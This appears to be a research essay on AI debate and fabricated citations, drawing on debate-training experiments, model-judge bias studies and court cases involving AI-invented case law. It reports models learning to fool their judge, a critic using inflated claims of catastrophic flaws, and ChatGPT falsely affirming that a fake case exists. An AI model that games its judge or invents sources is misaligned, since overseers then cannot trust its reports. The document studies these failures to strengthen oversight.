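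Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N to predict the effects of training without training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. An openly available model judged every combination. The researchers could calculate how accurate the proposer would become if it kept choosing the solution the judge rated highest. The main results cover 28 questions, including programming tasks, visual puzzles and formal proofs that a computer can check.

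On the programming tasks, choosing solutions to please the judge meant that it accepted more of them but fewer were correct. Adding a critic reversed this. A reply from the proposer further improved accuracy on the programming tasks and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs. Using the critique most likely to sway the judge, rather than an ordinary one, made no clear difference. The researchers say their questions may have been too easy, or their samples too small, to show an effect.

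They also noticed that the critic would often name several supposed flaws, admit that they weren't flaws, and only then find a real one. By that point the judge had reason to doubt it. To save money, the researchers hadn't let the critic think privately before it wrote. An honest critic of citations could lose the judge's trust in the same way if it questioned three genuine studies before reaching the invented one.

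Google DeepMind's experiment with Alice and Bob is the strongest evidence that debate improves training itself. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice on the judge's approval alone, her rewards kept rising, but her solutions improved only briefly and then got worse because she had learned to fool the judge. When Bob criticised her solutions, her accuracy rose to a higher level and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's approval and training on the correct answers. For example, if those two methods reached 60% and 80% accuracy, debate would reach about 69%.

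Bob was less impressive. He pointed out real mistakes, but he also wrote in bold and capital letters and told the judge that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Kenton and colleagues had to limit how much he could write, because in early tests without a limit he fooled the judge and Alice's accuracy collapsed. In another 2026 experiment, critics that learned to object to everything behaved much the same way.

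The researchers don't require Bob to be truthful. They compare him to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case he can whatever the facts, and they discard everything he says once training is over. This is sensible in mathematics, where the judge can check his objections against the solution. In a debate about compound K, a critic with the same freedom could invent a study that contradicts a true answer, and training would then push Alice away from the truth.

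The experiment also allowed almost no appeals to authority, so the best result so far for debate as a training method provides little evidence of how well debate handles them.

### Do model judges believe fake references?

Other researchers have tested how references affect judges when there is no debate. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen et al., 2024) found that attaching fake references to answers could change which answer a judge preferred. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye et al., 2024) included this weakness, which it calls authority bias, in a longer list of biases in model judges. The size of the effect varied between models.

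This is the habit that would make fabrication pay, and Naboulsi's simple scoring model had it in a cruder form.

These tests don't include an opposing debater, who is supposed to expose fake references. A judge impressed by a fake reference might change its mind when another debater points out that the journal doesn't exist. It might also become suspicious of genuine references after a false accusation. The tests used models from 2024, and newer judges may be harder to impress. But a judge that resists obviously fake references could still believe a plausible one, since nothing in the text of a well-made fake shows that it is fake.

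Other biases could make the problem worse. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that model judges favoured longer arguments, even when they were weaker. An invented study with a patient count, a date and a percentage makes an argument longer as well as more precise. The researchers controlled for length with a strict word limit, which would also limit how much detail a fabricator could add. The paper also reports that some judges changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. In a quarter of the cases where GPT-4-Turbo did this, it was more than 98% confident both times.

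### What would a direct test look like?

A direct test needs dishonest debaters who are free to invent sources, a judge whose ability to check those sources varies, and researchers who know which sources are real. Researchers could make this practical by writing 200 reports of studies on imaginary drugs, which no model could remember from its training, and giving the debaters but not the judge access to them.

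They could then divide the debates into groups:

| Group | What the judge can check | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Software labels each quotation | Whether debate works as well as it did with stories |
| Costly | The judge can look up one source in each debate | Whether an opponent can direct the judge to the false one |
| Closed | Nothing | Whether the opponent's objections alone help the judge |

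In each group, half of the dishonest debaters would be limited to citing genuine reports, while the other half could also invent them. Some judges would hear only one adviser, as in consultancy, to show how much the opponent contributes. The researchers could also vary whether the honest debater has the full collection, since without it the debater can't be sure that a report is invented.

The test would need about 350 separate debates in each condition to distinguish reliably between judges who are right 60% of the time and judges who are right 70% of the time. (This assumes the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.) It would also have to include training, because untrained models may be poor liars, as GPT-4 was in 2023. The main measure to track during training would be the share of debates with an invented source.

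The closed group would be the most informative. The earlier calculation about two worlds predicts that once dishonest debaters can imitate honest ones, judges will do no better than guessing from how often such sources are real. If judges stayed well above that level even after long training, that would be good news for debate, because it would mean liars were still revealing their dishonesty somehow, perhaps by contradicting themselves under cross-examination. If accuracy fell to the predicted level while the verified group did well, it would suggest that the success of the story experiments depended on the quotation software.

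None of the experiments above combines these parts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* removed the quotations but didn't let debaters present false ones as evidence. In the small 2026 experiment with an oracle, researchers varied how often the judge could check but told the dishonest debater not to fabricate sources. The first test of prover-estimator debate let the estimator read the passage under discussion. Chen and colleagues used fake references but didn't let anyone object to them.

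## Do opponents catch false citations in court and in competitive debate?

Since 2023, lawsuits have provided a rough test of whether opponents catch false citations. People now regularly file documents citing cases that a language model made up, and each side gains by showing that the other has cited a case that doesn't exist.

Fake case citations are unusually easy to catch because court decisions are mostly public and have standard reference numbers. A lawyer can often look one up for free in a few minutes. If opponents still miss these fakes, they will probably miss more when checking is harder. Factual evidence is also harder for courts to assess, since it often depends on expert witnesses, whom Brewer thinks jurors can't properly evaluate.

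### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. The federal judge who heard the case, Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), describes what happened next:

1. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the deadline set by the treaty on international flights.
2. On March 1, Mata's lawyers answered with a series of court decisions, arguing that an airline's bankruptcy stops the clock. One of the decisions was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.
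3. On March 15, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of these decisions, and that the few they had found didn't support Mata's argument. They named seven that were missing.
4. Castel searched for the decisions himself and couldn't find several of them either.
5. In April, he ordered Mata's lawyers to file copies of nine decisions and threatened to dismiss the case if they didn't.
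6. On April 25, they filed copies or excerpts of eight. ChatGPT had invented six of these.
7. On May 25, after Castel had ordered them to explain themselves, they admitted it for the first time. In June, he imposed a $5,000 penalty and made them write to their client and to each judge named as the author of a fake.

The opponent found the problem with the citations within two weeks and told the judge exactly where to look, much as proponents of debate hope. But the other side admitted the problem only after another ten weeks and several court orders.

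One of Mata's lawyers had looked for *Varghese* and couldn't find it, but said nothing. He testified that he had thought the missing cases might be unpublished or hard to access. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". An honest debater that asked a copy of its opponent whether a false citation was real might also be told that it was.

The order to produce the decisions helped because the longer texts contained more mistakes. *Varghese* starts with a claim over one man's death, then turns to a different man whose airline wouldn't let him board. Another fake cites itself as a precedent. A newer model could probably avoid these mistakes, but it would still have trouble with the reference numbers. The docket number and the place in the printed law reports given for *Varghese* each belonged to another case. The clerk of the court that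 supposedly decided it confirmed that it was fake.

This is a big advantage over the compound K case. A citation to a fake decision has to give a place in a public record, and a checker can prove the decision is fake by finding something else there. The invented registry study can be cited without giving a place in any such record.

### An invented case in a judge's order

Fake citations got as far as a court ruling in a Georgia divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, according to the appeal court's opinion (Watkins, 2025). The husband had notified his wife of the divorce by publishing a notice, and the trial court granted the divorce in July 2022. The wife, who had moved to Texas, later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her.

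The husband's lawyer cited invented cases in a document opposing the reopening of the divorce. The trial judge refused to reopen it in an order that relied on two of those cases. The same lawyer appears to have drafted the order.

The wife pointed out the two fake citations when she appealed. The husband's lawyer didn't respond to the accusation, and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. One of the invented citations supported a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees.

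Appeal courts normally presume that a trial judge followed the law, and the wife had no transcript of the hearing to show otherwise, but the two missing cases overcame that presumption. In June 2025, the appeal court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allowed.

An opponent did catch these fake citations, but only after they had helped decide the case. The wife could appeal, and the appeals court could look up the same citations. A training process has no similar check unless the developer audits debates after the verdict.

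### When neither side checks

Both sides cited nonexistent cases in a lawsuit that a lawyer, Tom Withers, brought against the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), the city's lawyers cited four such cases in two documents, and Withers's lawyers cited two more in their reply to one of those documents.

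The judge found all six fake citations. The lawyers on both sides learned that their own filings contained fakes only when the court ordered them in December 2025 to explain, so neither side seems to have challenged the other's citations before then. Two of the lawyers had used AI without checking the results, and the other two had signed documents without reviewing them.

This case is like a debate in which both sides cite false sources, except that the judge could look the sources up. Each side had a strong motive to expose the other, and checking would have been quick. But the lawyers didn't check their own citations, and people who don't check their own are unlikely to check their opponent's. Two copies of one AI model might share a blind spot in the same way.

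The judge removed all four lawyers from the case. Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026) reports that she also barred two of them from the district's courts for two years, and Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Sanctioned Over AI Use on Both Sides in Federal Case* (2026) also reports fines. Two months after the hearing on these penalties, but before the judge had decided on them, one of the lawyers cited more invented cases in a filing to a Louisiana court.

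Two New York appeals show that opponents don't always point out false citations. In one, described in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lender's lawyer noticed that the other side had cited six cases that didn't exist. The other side blamed formatting errors and continued to cite fake cases, for a total of 23. In the other appeal, the judges themselves noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases and ten misrepresented ones while preparing for the hearing. According to the UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, one judge asked the opposing lawyer why only the court had raised the problem.

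### How many fakes get through?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 cases in late November 2026. The quarterly count for 2026 fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

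Charlotin mainly credits better AI models for the decline, which is plausible, but the latest quarters are probably incomplete. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, whereas Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 cases in the whole database at the end of December 2025. Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since then, and he may well add more for 2026.

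Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed an October copy of the database. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The database records the kind of party, the AI tool, the type of error and the penalty, but not who noticed the error, so it can't show whether opponents, judges or clerks catch most fakes. Someone could find out by reading the decisions.

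The database also can't show what share of fakes anyone catches. It includes a case only if a court discusses the invented material, so it omits fakes that nobody noticed. The database is equally consistent with 2,500 cases having contained invented material, in which case its 2,334 cases would be 93% of the total, and with 50,000, in which case they would be less than 5%.

It also leaves out some of the false citations that opponents catch. If an opponent phones to say that a case doesn't exist and the lawyer withdraws the citation, the court may never write about it. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered", but we can't tell from the number of known cases whether he is right.

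Researchers could check every citation in a random sample of 10,000 legal briefs and count how many of the fakes the opponent or the court had noticed. Free software makes much of this practical. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares all the citations in a document with more than 18 million known ones and flags any it can't find.

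### Real cases that don't support the argument

That tool confirms only that a case exists. As Hicks points out, someone still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. A distorted citation therefore takes more work to catch than a fabricated one. The reverse was true in the compound K debate, because medical researchers have no index of hospital registries comparable to lawyers' nearly complete index of cases.

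Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that in a test, GPT-5, when it could search legal databases and the web, flagged every citation to a nonexistent case, 84% of the citations that misrepresented a real case, and 82.6% of the misquotations. A lawyer trying to mislead a court that used such a checker would therefore be more likely to succeed by misdescribing a real case than by inventing one.

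Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the website LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real ones and 20% were false quotations. Invented cases may be the most common because language models make that error most often, or just because people notice it most easily. As invented cases become easier to catch, misrepresentations may make up more of the remaining errors.

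### Evidence rules in school debate

The National Speech and Debate Association sets strict rules about sources for American school debaters. Recent editions of its High School Unified Manual define four violations.

| Violation | What the debater has done |
|---|---|
| Non-existent evidence | Failed to produce the original source on request, or produced one that doesn't contain the evidence |
| Distortion | Added or removed words in a way that significantly changes the author's conclusion |
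| Straw argument | Presented a view as the author's own when the author mentioned it only to reject or describe it |
| Clipping | Claimed to have read a whole marked passage aloud after skipping part of it |

A debater can question a source's quality in an ordinary argument, and the round continues. But if a debater formally accuses the other team of one of these violations, the judge stops the round and examines the evidence. If there was a violation, the team that used the evidence loses the round, and in serious cases the tournament may disqualify the debater. Otherwise, the accusing team loses the round.

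This penalty for false accusations is much larger than the small payments Barnes and Christiano proposed. A team with an even chance of winning should make a formal accusation only if it thinks the judge is more than 50% likely to uphold it. But a team that is losing badly risks little by making one. If its chance of winning is 10%, an accusation with an 11% chance of success is worthwhile. An AI critic trained under this rule might learn to accuse its opponent of fabrication only when it was losing.

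The definition of non-existent evidence is the most useful part of these rules. A debater who can't produce a cited study has broken the rule, so the judge doesn't have to prove that the study doesn't exist. Honest debaters can prepare by bringing copies, but there is no genuine copy of an invented study.

The definition also excludes genuine studies of closed records, as does any rule that rejects unchecked sources by default. This does little harm in a school tournament, because debaters can choose other evidence and nobody's treatment depends on the result.

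Debaters also have little time to check citations. In policy debate, a common American format, two teams of two argue for about 90 minutes. Many speakers read at around 300 words a minute, or about 2,400 words in an eight-minute opening speech. The other side then gets three minutes to ask questions. It can request a source but can't investigate everything it has just heard.

### What former debaters think

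In an online discussion in 2026, a former policy debater suggested that AI debate borrow more from these formats. For example, policy debaters may not introduce new arguments in their final speeches. A similar rule might stop an AI critic from saving its main objection until the other side can no longer answer.

Two other former debaters, who now work on AI debate, replied that human formats teach more about how debate fails than about how to make it work. One of them, who had won a very large international tournament, said debaters pick up whatever judges reward, such as speaking very fast or misusing the phrase "structural reasons". This researcher had seen something similar in AI debates.

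The other said that the most competitive formats had become games with hardly any fixed rules, in which debaters often don't discuss the official topic at all. This researcher also pointed out that human debaters present their whole case at the start, while the theory of AI debate is about arguments too large to write out, which the debaters explore one branch at a time. Requiring a complete opening case would limit the questions that debate could answer. Even so, the researcher thought an AI judge could enforce a version of the rule against late arguments, letting debaters raise a new point only in response to something new.

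The former policy debater accepted much of this, but still thought that strict rules had solved some problems that looser formats hadn't.

These objections apply most to copying the structure of a human debate. They apply less to requiring debaters to produce their sources, which would work just as well in a debate that follows one branch at a time. But if AI debaters lost whenever they couldn't produce a source, training might teach them to cite whatever was easiest to produce, even when better evidence existed.

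### What could AI debate borrow?

The duty to produce a source is the most promising candidate, but the judge shouldn't accept a copy from the debater that cited the source. Software could fetch it from the publisher or an archive instead. In *Mata v. Avianca*, when Judge Castel asked for copies of the cited cases, the lawyers gave him text that ChatGPT had written. A modern model could write an entire convincing paper, with tables, in a few minutes.

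Penalties can also be applied to models, but courts are a poor guide to how large they should be. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. That may be less than a client stands to gain from a false citation, and by the audit inequality, a small penalty deters fabrication only if checks are frequent. Lawyers also risk losing their reputations and licences, whereas the only penalty a model faces is whatever the developer puts into its reward.

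Courts are often more lenient with people who admit a mistake early. When an opponent formally asks for sanctions under the federal rules, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. This is sensible for honest errors, and a similar rule could let an AI debater withdraw a study it had misremembered. But if withdrawing always carried no penalty, a dishonest debater could cite an invented study every time and drop it whenever the opponent objected. A small deduction for each withdrawal would make this less attractive.

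How much time debaters have to check citations depends partly on how the debate is designed. A developer can give an AI opponent a search tool and let it look up 200 citations before it replies, which no school debater could do. The developer can also run an automatic check on every citation before the judge reads the debate. Such a check would probably have flagged all six invented citations in the Mississippi case, which neither side had checked.

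None of this helps with a source that an honest debater can't produce. A court can sometimes order a hospital to hand over its records, and a witness who defies such an order risks punishment. An AI judge has no such power over the hospital in the compound K case.
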